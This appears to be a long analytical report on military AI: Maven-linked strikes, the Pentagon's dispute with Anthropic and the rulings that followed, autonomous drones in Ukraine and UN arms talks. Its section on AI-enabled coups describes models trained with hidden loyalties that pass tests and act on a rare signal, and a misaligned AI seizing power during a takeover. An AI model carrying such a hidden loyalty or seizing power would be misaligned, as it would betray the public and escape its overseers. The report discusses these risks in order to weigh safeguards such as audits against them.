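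Airwars could also examine separately the part of 2017 when the new rules applied but Maven had not yet arrived. If strikes and deaths had already risen sharply by then, that would largely rule out the software as the cause. A proper test would compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, but the Pentagon keeps that information classified. The Intercept, which published the study with Airwars, conceded that establishing AI's role from the available cases was "nigh impossible".

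Individual cases show more about how AI can contribute to a death. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Barakat, a survivor, the men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed two of them and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected the claim that it had harmed civilians. Maven correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify the people in it. Without the software, the men would probably have driven past unseen.

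Central Command said in 2024 that Maven had helped identify the targets of a series of air strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

### Could AI have saved the school?

Defenders of military AI can also point to Minab. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this particular mistake, because a closer analysis of satellite images or a simple internet search would have found the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could compare every planned target with a service such as Google Maps and send anything suspicious to a person. If that check had flagged one target in 20, analysts would have had about 17 a day to review during the Iran campaign, a small amount of work to avoid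 the deadliest known strike of the war.

The idea that AI could reduce civilian harm predates the war. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) drew on thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify the kinds of error AI might prevent. In one incident, a pilot connected a reported threat with the wrong place and hit civilians and friendly troops. Software that tracks who is where could plausibly have warned the pilot. A member of the Maven team made a similar argument about the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. The team member blamed Google, which had left the project after its employees protested, and made the untestable claim that the ten would have lived if AI had been monitoring the drone's camera feed.

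This is a good argument for a particular use of AI, but the Pentagon had mostly bought AI for a different purpose. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the current systems are mainly meant to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

A warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. The analyst in 2019 gave the same warning an automated check would have, but it was not passed on because two computer systems were not connected. Better software would fix that, but not the problem CNN's sources described, in which commanders received warnings about old intelligence and went ahead.

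Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying profession that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. If he is right, AI is attractive partly because it makes up for a shortage of targeting experts, but the military would need those same experts to catch the AI's mistakes.

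### The response so far

The Pentagon was moving to restore as many as half of the roles that Hegseth had eliminated, according to Raw Story's *Hegseth's swagger meets a reckoning as Pentagon moves to unwind 'pugnacious' purge* (2026), which relays a report in *The Atlantic*. The Pentagon also announced a programme for AI agents after the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the gaps between its databases. Connecting those databases would probably do more to prevent another school strike than restoring the roles or using AI agents.

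Congress can still force the Pentagon to disclose some information. In a legally required report published in August, the Pentagon accepted that two American attacks in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) ranks this among the largest tolls that the US government has recognised in recent years. In *Questions for Congress*, a November article on AI targeting, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out what legislators should ask defence officials about how they protect civilians.

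Elsewhere, the public is learning less than before. American forces carried out at least 104 air strikes in Somalia in the first eleven months of 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), but US Africa Command stopped publishing its estimates of casualties and civilian harm in 2025. Another study like the one by Airwars would therefore lack those estimates. The Pentagon's main AI office has a new name and a redesigned website, and experts cited in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) said it should share more with the public, as it used to.

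Voters may have been a stronger check than any of these, though a slow one. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the danger kept most oil tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with victory. Support for the war has fallen steeply, and Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that it probably contributed to the Republicans' defeats in the November midterm elections.

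## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to deny the Pentagon two uses of its model Claude, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. Nobody is known to have died because of the dispute, but it tested whether a private company can refuse a government. Voters can punish a government only after it has acted, while a soldier who disobeys an order or a company that declines to sell can sometimes stop it beforehand. The dispute also matters because some researchers think AI will replace the people who used to refuse.

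### Two conditions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them more freedom than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon accepted those terms in July 2025, when it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), drawing on the two sides' emails.

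That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind. He also offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

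Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no vendor would hold a veto over his department. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, and said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

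Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude. Claude was still part of the military's targeting system when the war with Iran began on the morning of 28 February.

### Two courts, two answers

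Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
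| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale rested on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decision. Michael warned that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during an operation. But the company showed, without contradiction, that it cannot change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, or see what users ask it. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

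Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic, in violation of the First Amendment. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott the company. The Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere.

The appeals court read the 2018 law much more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judges Katsas and Rao held that the law requires no bad motive, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military cannot keep using old versions "trapped in amber". Judge Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been concerned with deceptive sabotage, not a company openly enforcing its own terms. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the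 Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The different definitions explain much of the disagreement, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But Lin and the majority disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and Lin's account better explains the angry announcements and the hurried memo. On either account, Anthropic could probably have avoided the designation by signing, so the government was really penalising it for refusing.

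The war seems to have weakened the courts as a check. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict. The claim about threat and weak constraint predicts such deference, although American judges deferred to the military in wartime long before AI.

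On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but it cannot stop its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

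### Who should decide?

The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He argues that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, who might refuse a mission for commercial reasons or because they dislike the party in power.

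Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time for an exception to one of the red lines. If that is accurate, the arrangement would be useless to an officer with minutes to stop a missile. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, which press reports identify as the January capture of Venezuela's president. Before the designation, Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

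These are good reasons to choose another supplier, but much weaker reasons to cut a company off from every firm that works with the military.

Anthropic's best argument is that the word "lawful" covers too much. American agencies can buy location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. To spend an hour a year reading the records of each of the roughly 260 million American adults, an agency would need about 130,000 full-time analysts, and Congress would notice the expense. Legislators never had to decide whether to forbid this because no agency could afford it. A language model could read the same records for a small fraction of the cost.

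The argument about weapons is simpler, since Anthropic is a manufacturer saying that its product isn't fit for a particular purpose. Neither condition would have restrained the Pentagon much. Both existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. It would have had to rely on officials to obey the terms or on someone to report a breach.

Congress could settle the matter by writing the limits into law, which would also answer the objection that nobody elected Amodei. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved some rules. In October the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still pressing for guardrails in the 2027 defence bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

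### What the other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It accepted "all lawful" uses but said the contract also set limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Klare reports that the Pentagon has recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role.

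Project Maven had also continued without Google. A company's refusal is a weak check as long as the government needs only one willing supplier. If five companies could do the work and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is only about 33%.

A coup or a massacre may need many army units to obey at once. If a plot needs ten units and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is about 11%. Real units don't decide independently, but the example shows why a few commanders who are reluctant to obey can do more to stop a plot than a company with strong principles.

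Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties for refusing would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, which may discourage other companies from refusing. Those companies' engineers may be harder to replace than the companies themselves. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### What if soldiers can be replaced?

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could end this dependence and let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The paper identifies three risk factors.

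One risk is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. A president could replace soldiers, police and civil servants with systems trained to put the president's orders above the law. Each step might look like ordinary modernisation, and by the time the president gave an illegal order, few people would be left to disobey it.

Another risk is hidden loyalty. Someone who controls a model's training, perhaps a company executive or a senior official, could make it secretly serve them. The model would pass its tests, be deployed by the military, and act on that loyalty only when that person needed it to. If it also helped to build later models, it could build the same loyalty into them.

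The third is exclusive access. A few people inside a company or government might have the most capable systems to themselves, and could use them to plan, hack or design weapons while everyone else relied on weaker ones. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) likewise expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and warn that this could lead to an "undetected" accumulation of power that disrupts democratic institutions.

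The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic touches on two of these. In his memo, Michael warned of "hidden biases or backdoors", which is close to the worry about hidden loyalty. He had no evidence that Claude contained any, but the general fear is reasonable and applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic. Hegseth insisted that no vendor could limit how he used a model, which is a small step towards AI that obeys only its commander. Restricting use to lawful purposes still rules out a coup, at least while someone other than the commander decides what is lawful.

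### When soldiers refused, and when they obeyed

In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army, the KGB and the interior ministry detained Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, and sent tanks into Moscow. Together they formally commanded nearly all the armed force in the country. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building, surrounded by crowds. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm it, some army units went over to Yeltsin, and the coup collapsed on the third day, after three protesters had died. Nobody carried out the assault, though some officers may have exaggerated their defiance once it was clear which side had won.

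In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out, and that he had not obeyed. Enough legislators got inside to vote the decree down, and it lasted about six hours.

China's leaders had more success getting troops to obey in 1989. General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Party replaced and later imprisoned him, and brought in units from around the country. On the night of 3 June, those units shot their way into the city, killing at least hundreds of people and perhaps thousands. Security forces in Iran also obeyed when their government ordered them to fire on crowds in January 2026.

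Refusal has mattered most when other officers joined it. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes coups as coordination games, in which officers mainly try to join the side they expect to win. A visible refusal changes what other officers expect. Yeltsin could offer them a rival government to join, and the crowd meant that an assault risked heavy bloodshed. Xu was a single general, and the Party could remove him before others followed.

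A force of machines would remove this process, because a thousand copies of one model would not watch one another for signs of doubt. They would all obey or all refuse, depending on their training. That could have allowed the failed coup in Moscow to succeed, but it would probably have changed little in Beijing except the speed of the crackdown, since the Party found enough soldiers anyway.

### How far off is this?

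The most obvious objection is that governments still need people. Armies need soldiers to hold buildings, mechanics to repair vehicles and technicians to run data centres. The dispute with Anthropic is a small example of this dependence, because the Pentagon needed months to remove one model from its systems. A leader who seized a capital would still need power station workers, bank staff and provincial police to cooperate. In the near term, AI is more likely to reduce the number of people a ruler needs than to remove the need for them.

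That is still a serious change. In the earlier example, reducing the number of units a plot needs from ten to two would raise the chance that they all obey from about 11% to 64%.

Rival centres of power are another obstacle to an AI-enabled coup. In a country with several leading AI companies, state governments, independent courts and an opposition that could win the next election, a plotter faces other people with capable AI of their own. The argument that AI could enable a coup is strongest if one project gets far ahead or the government brings all advanced AI under its control, and much weaker if the best systems are only months ahead of the next best.

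Plotters would also have to trust the AI. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the leader of such a coup could not easily use people to control the AI during the takeover, so a misaligned system could seize power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter but not a reckless one, and it means that a failed coup could be worse than a successful one.

### Four safeguards

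Davidson and his co-authors want AI in government and the military to follow the law rather than any one person, and to refuse to help with a coup. The Pentagon could accept this without giving up "all lawful uses", since it would limit only unlawful ones. Deciding what the law requires can be hard, and American judges spent months on Anthropic's designations and still disagreed. But an order to arrest legislators on their way to a vote is a much easier case, and a model could plausibly learn to refuse it. A leader could still get around the refusal by retraining the model or by changing the law, as Xinjiang's government did when it legalised the camps after opening them. Control over retraining therefore also needs to be divided.

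Shared access would give legislatures, courts and other bodies AI as capable as the president's. The United States took a step toward this in August 2025, when Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, announced a plan to supply Claude to all three branches of government. But the agency is part of the executive branch, and it suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform the day Trump denounced the company. Congress and the courts would have more secure access with their own contracts. Buying from several companies also limits the damage if one model has a hidden loyalty, though it makes it easier to ignore any one company's refusal.

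Audits are the main defence against hidden loyalties. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers already test each new version of Claude before the military uses it. But testers can try only a tiny share of possible instructions, so they could miss a loyalty designed to stay dormant until a rare signal. Inspecting the training process as well would help. Stix and colleagues propose that companies limit who can use their most advanced internal systems, set up a board to oversee that use and tell government agencies what the systems can do. If the president is the plotter, telling only the president's agencies would make things worse, so auditors should report to legislators too.

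Whistleblower protection probably costs the least of the four measures. Much of what the public knows about the camps in Xinjiang and the target lists in Gaza comes from insiders who leaked documents or talked to reporters. Such protection becomes less useful as machines take over the work, because fewer people see what happens. Automated systems can keep complete records of every order they receive, but those records can replace a witness only if someone outside the chain of command is allowed to read them.

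## The war in Ukraine and the talks on autonomous weapons

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 turned the country into the main testing ground for autonomous weapons. Armies there have begun to automate some of their soldiers' work, mainly because jamming cuts drones off from their pilots and because pilots are scarce. Meanwhile, diplomats in Geneva have failed to agree on binding rules for these weapons. Outsiders have not yet confirmed that weapons that choose their own targets have killed many people, so the case mainly shows how states treat limits on a weapon they think they need.

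### Why armies want drones that can finish an attack alone

Most attack drones at the front are small quadcopters that cost roughly $500 and carry an explosive charge. The pilot sits several kilometres away, watches the drone's camera feed through goggles and steers by radio. A jammer near the target drowns out the commands with noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so if the pilot is 10 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 200 metres from it, the noise arrives 50², or 2,500, times as strong as the commands. A drone therefore tends to lose contact in the last few hundred metres, when it most needs steering. Researchers at RUSI estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month.

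Software can take over for that last stretch. The pilot flies towards a vehicle and marks it on the screen. A small computer on the drone stores what the vehicle looks like, finds it in each video frame and steers to keep it in the centre. The software can lose the vehicle in smoke or switch to a similar object nearby. The pilot cannot call off the attack once the link is lost.

Kateryna Bondar wrote in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. If a drone costs $500 and 15% of drones hit, each hit costs about $3,300. If the guidance adds $100 per drone and raises the hit rate to 75%, each hit costs $800. The real gain is probably smaller, since developers have an interest in quoting high figures, but an army would find it hard to give up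 even half that gain.

The shortage of pilots is a more lasting reason for autonomy than jamming, especially for Ukraine, which has far fewer people than Russia. Armies can avoid jamming without autonomy: since 2024 both sides have flown drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them for ten kilometres or more, so there is no radio link to jam and the pilot stays in control until impact. But the cable can snag, and every drone still needs its own pilot.

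### What the two armies have used

Ukraine bought nearly two million drones in 2024, and by Bondar's count about 10,000 of them, or 0.5%, had AI guidance. A person still picks the target with this kind of guidance. The share of drones with it has probably risen a good deal since 2024. In 2025 the drone software company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, though the defence ministry planned to buy 4.5 million small attack drones that year.

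Groups of drones that coordinate with one another have also reached the front. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones. People chose the target, and the software worked out when each drone should strike.

Evidence that drones have chosen targets themselves is much weaker. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out attacks on a small scale without human oversight. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets. The service's engineers had found a computer inside it that was powerful enough to recognise objects, but this doesn't establish that the drone selected its own target in any particular attack. Both sources also had an interest in making these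 claims, since Saker was selling drones and Ukraine wanted its allies to stop the chips used in such computers from reaching Russia.

In November 2026, campaigners against autonomous weapons said that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few cases, but that no army had deployed them widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Campaigners have reason to stress the danger, so their statement is fairly good evidence that wide use had not begun.

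UN investigators concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone crews had hunted civilians in and around the city of Kherson, and that the killings were a crime against humanity. By that April, UN monitors had counted 395 civilians killed by short-range drones across the war. A rule requiring human control would not have helped in Kherson, where human crews flew the drones and could see their victims on screen. Autonomy could still make such a campaign worse, because it would need fewer crews and leave fewer people who might refuse or testify.

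### Twelve years of talks

States first discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as incendiary bombs. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Its great success was the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before any army had widely used them. Its last new protocol, agreed in 2003, deals with clearing unexploded munitions.

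Most supporters of new law want a combination of bans and rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed an influential version in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and any designed to attack people. It would limit the kinds of target, area and duration of operations using other autonomous weapons, and require people to supervise those weapons and be able to switch them off. Some states would ban only weapons that cannot comply with the existing laws of war.

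Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that an expert group agreed in early September 2026 on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. The text was weaker than earlier drafts. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours behind closed doors removing provisions. They deleted requirements that systems be "predictable" and "reliable", and that a person verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of other delegations. Removing the verification requirement is strange given what happened in Minab, where several people failed to check an old record.

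The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate one by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the wording.

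| When | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or perhaps "consider and formulate", a protocol or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
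| 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate", by consensus, an instrument |

The final version gives states two years to propose rules. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that these rules could be legally binding or optional. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement". That praise is generous, but the talks previously had no deadline.

Russia did most of the blocking, but accounts differ on the American role. Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both countries. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a report in the *Guardian*, says diplomats saw the Russians as filibustering and the Americans as looking for a compromise. But the United States had proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. Both accounts may be right, since the Americans could get a weak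 text without refusing a stronger one themselves.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push. China, Iran and Ukraine said they supported a new protocol or would accept one. The position of the larger European states is less clear. Bot Mutiny reports that European and NATO states were open to a protocol, but also lists Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

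### Votes and summits elsewhere

No state can veto a resolution in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on weapons aren't binding. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, first voted on autonomous weapons in November 2023. The vote was 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) by Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of campaign groups. Computer Weekly lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as voting against, and China, Iran and Israel among those that abstained. Stop Killer Robots counted 161 votes to 3 in 2024, 156 to 5 in 2025 and 163 in favour in 2026. The resolutions call for talks and express concern, so voting in favour commits a government to very little.

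A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has sought voluntary commitments, but it is losing support. China endorsed the declaration at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the next one in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, signed its declaration. China, Israel, Russia and the United States did not sign. The declaration was meant to put the general principles of the earlier summits into practice, which may be why fewer governments signed it.

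### Why agreement is hard

An inspector can count missiles or mines. But a drone that waits for a pilot's command and a drone that attacks by itself can be the same machine with different software, and an army can change the software after the inspector has left. States also do not want rivals to read their code, since it would show how to fool the weapon. (The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors either.)

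Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban, proposed a partial solution in 2013. An army would keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered, and deposit a short digital fingerprint of the record with an international body. If someone later questioned the attack, the army would have to produce the record, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered it. This would work well for attacks an army admits to. But an army could leave an attack out of the system, and investigators would then need wreckage or witnesses to prove it had happened.

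GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Read literally, this excludes nearly every guided drone now known to fly in Ukraine, because the pilot selects the target before the software takes over. An army could also keep a weapon outside the definition by having one officer approve 50 targets at a time. A wider definition would cover the drones, but it would also cover ship defences that have fired automatically at incoming missiles since the 1980s, which no navy will give up.

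The third obstacle is each state's fear of being the only one bound by a treaty, a direct result of the security dilemma. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, and Ukraine moved to stop applying it. All six are democracies that had accepted the ban, and they changed their minds when they felt in danger from Russia, which had never joined. This is some of the clearest support for the claim that states under threat are less willing to restrain themselves, at least where restraint depends on what other states do.

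Ukraine's openness to a protocol on autonomous weapons seems to suggest the opposite. It could be sincere, since a ban that also bound Russia would protect Ukrainian towns. It also carried little risk, because Ukraine could expect Russia to block the protocol. Russia's position fits a wish for freedom of action better than it fits fear. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who said in 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different".

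### A treaty, national rules or the law as it stands

The best argument for a treaty is that it can change behaviour even among states that refuse to sign. After talks in the CCW produced only weak rules on mines in the 1990s, campaigners pursued a ban outside it, and willing states finished a treaty in 1997. Recorded casualties from mines fell by more than half over the next fifteen years or so, although China, Russia and the United States never joined. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the *Guardian* that negotiators can write a treaty within 15 months. Løvold thinks serious states will now have to negotiate outside the CCW. The comparison with mines is limited because most armies had come to see mines as dispensable, whereas they see autonomy as the future of warfare.

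National rules are quicker to write than international agreements and can be more precise. The United States has had a directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012 and last revised it in 2023. It permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must test each system under realistic conditions. For many autonomous weapons, senior officials must also approve development and then, in a second review, fielding. A state can adopt such rules without waiting for its rivals, and doing so helps protect its own troops from weapons that malfunction.

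But a government can drop its own rules as easily as it made them. The directive already lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review when the military has an urgent need. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could waive the rest of the directive, since it is not a statute. Congress could prevent that by putting the main requirements into law.

Opponents of new law argue that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Whatever weapon they use, commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Opponents also argue that a treaty might ban something that would have saved lives. A drone that keeps its lock on a tank, for example, may do less harm than one that drifts into a house after losing its signal. This is a serious argument about guidance in the last few hundred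 metres, which a sensible treaty would not restrict. It is less persuasive for weapons that select people as targets, because existing law does not specify how well software must tell a farmer from a soldier, or who is responsible for its mistakes.

### What civilian AI laws leave out

Laws on civilian AI will not fill the gap. The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive of them, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. If police later use a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, exempts systems used only for defence or national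 security. California similarly excludes lawful federal activity, as described earlier.

The EU's AI Act exempts military AI partly because member states keep control of their own national security, and because a civilian regulator would struggle to inspect secret weapons. The Act's preamble also says that international law is the more appropriate way to regulate AI in the use of lethal force. But international law still has no specific rules on the subject after the November conference.

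### Could swarms become weapons of mass destruction?

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who co-wrote *TASRA*, has long argued that autonomous weapons could cause mass casualties. A rifle or a piloted drone needs a person to operate it, so killing a million people takes a great many operators. If weapons find their own targets, a small group can kill as many people as its budget allows. Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, argued in 2020 that large armed swarms without human control should count as weapons of mass destruction, because they could kill on that scale and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers.

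A state could afford enough autonomous drones to kill a million people. If a drone with recognition software costs $600, half of them fail, and each of the others kills one person, the state would need two million drones, which would cost $1.2 billion. Ukraine planned to buy more than four million small attack drones in 2025 alone.

Delivery is much harder. If each packed drone takes up ten litres, a 40-foot shipping container holds about 6,700, so two million would fill about 300 containers. Small quadcopters fly perhaps 10 to 20 km, so someone would have to bring the containers close to the victims and open them undetected. In June 2025, after about a year and a half of preparation, Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in trucks and attacked air bases deep inside Russia. An attack with two million drones would be about 17,000 times as large.

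People would also defend themselves. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, made this objection in 2017 to *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones hunt students and politicians. He thought states would build countermeasures, and that simple barriers such as nets would stop small drones. Kherson has since hung nets over some of its streets. Most people can also go indoors, and a drone that uses its small charge to break a window has none left for the people inside. But jamming a pilot's radio, one of the cheapest defences in Ukraine today, would not work against a drone that has no pilot.

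A government might use drones for mass killing because they would let it choose its victims. They could kill the men of one district, or people on a list, while leaving the buildings standing and involving few soldiers who might object. Governments have other means of mass killing, though. A state that can build two million drones can usually build bombs and artillery too, and the killers in Rwanda needed little technology. A mass drone attack on a nuclear power would also invite nuclear retaliation.

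A sudden attack on a city is therefore probably less of a worry than a long campaign by a government fighting rebels in a region it already controls. The government could bring in its containers of drones by road, and its victims would have few defences and no allies. At 1,000 deaths a day, the campaign would kill more than a million people in less than three years. Nobody has shown that current drones could recognise individuals well enough for this in smoke, crowds or bad light, but the factories to make the drones already exist.

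## Nuclear false alarms and AI in crisis decisions

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Within minutes, the computers in a bunker south of Moscow were showing five. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Petrov reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he knew that the military had rushed the satellites into service. Ground radar had not confirmed a launch, though real missiles would at first have been beyond its range. Petrov later said he had been only about half sure that the alarm was false. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket flames.

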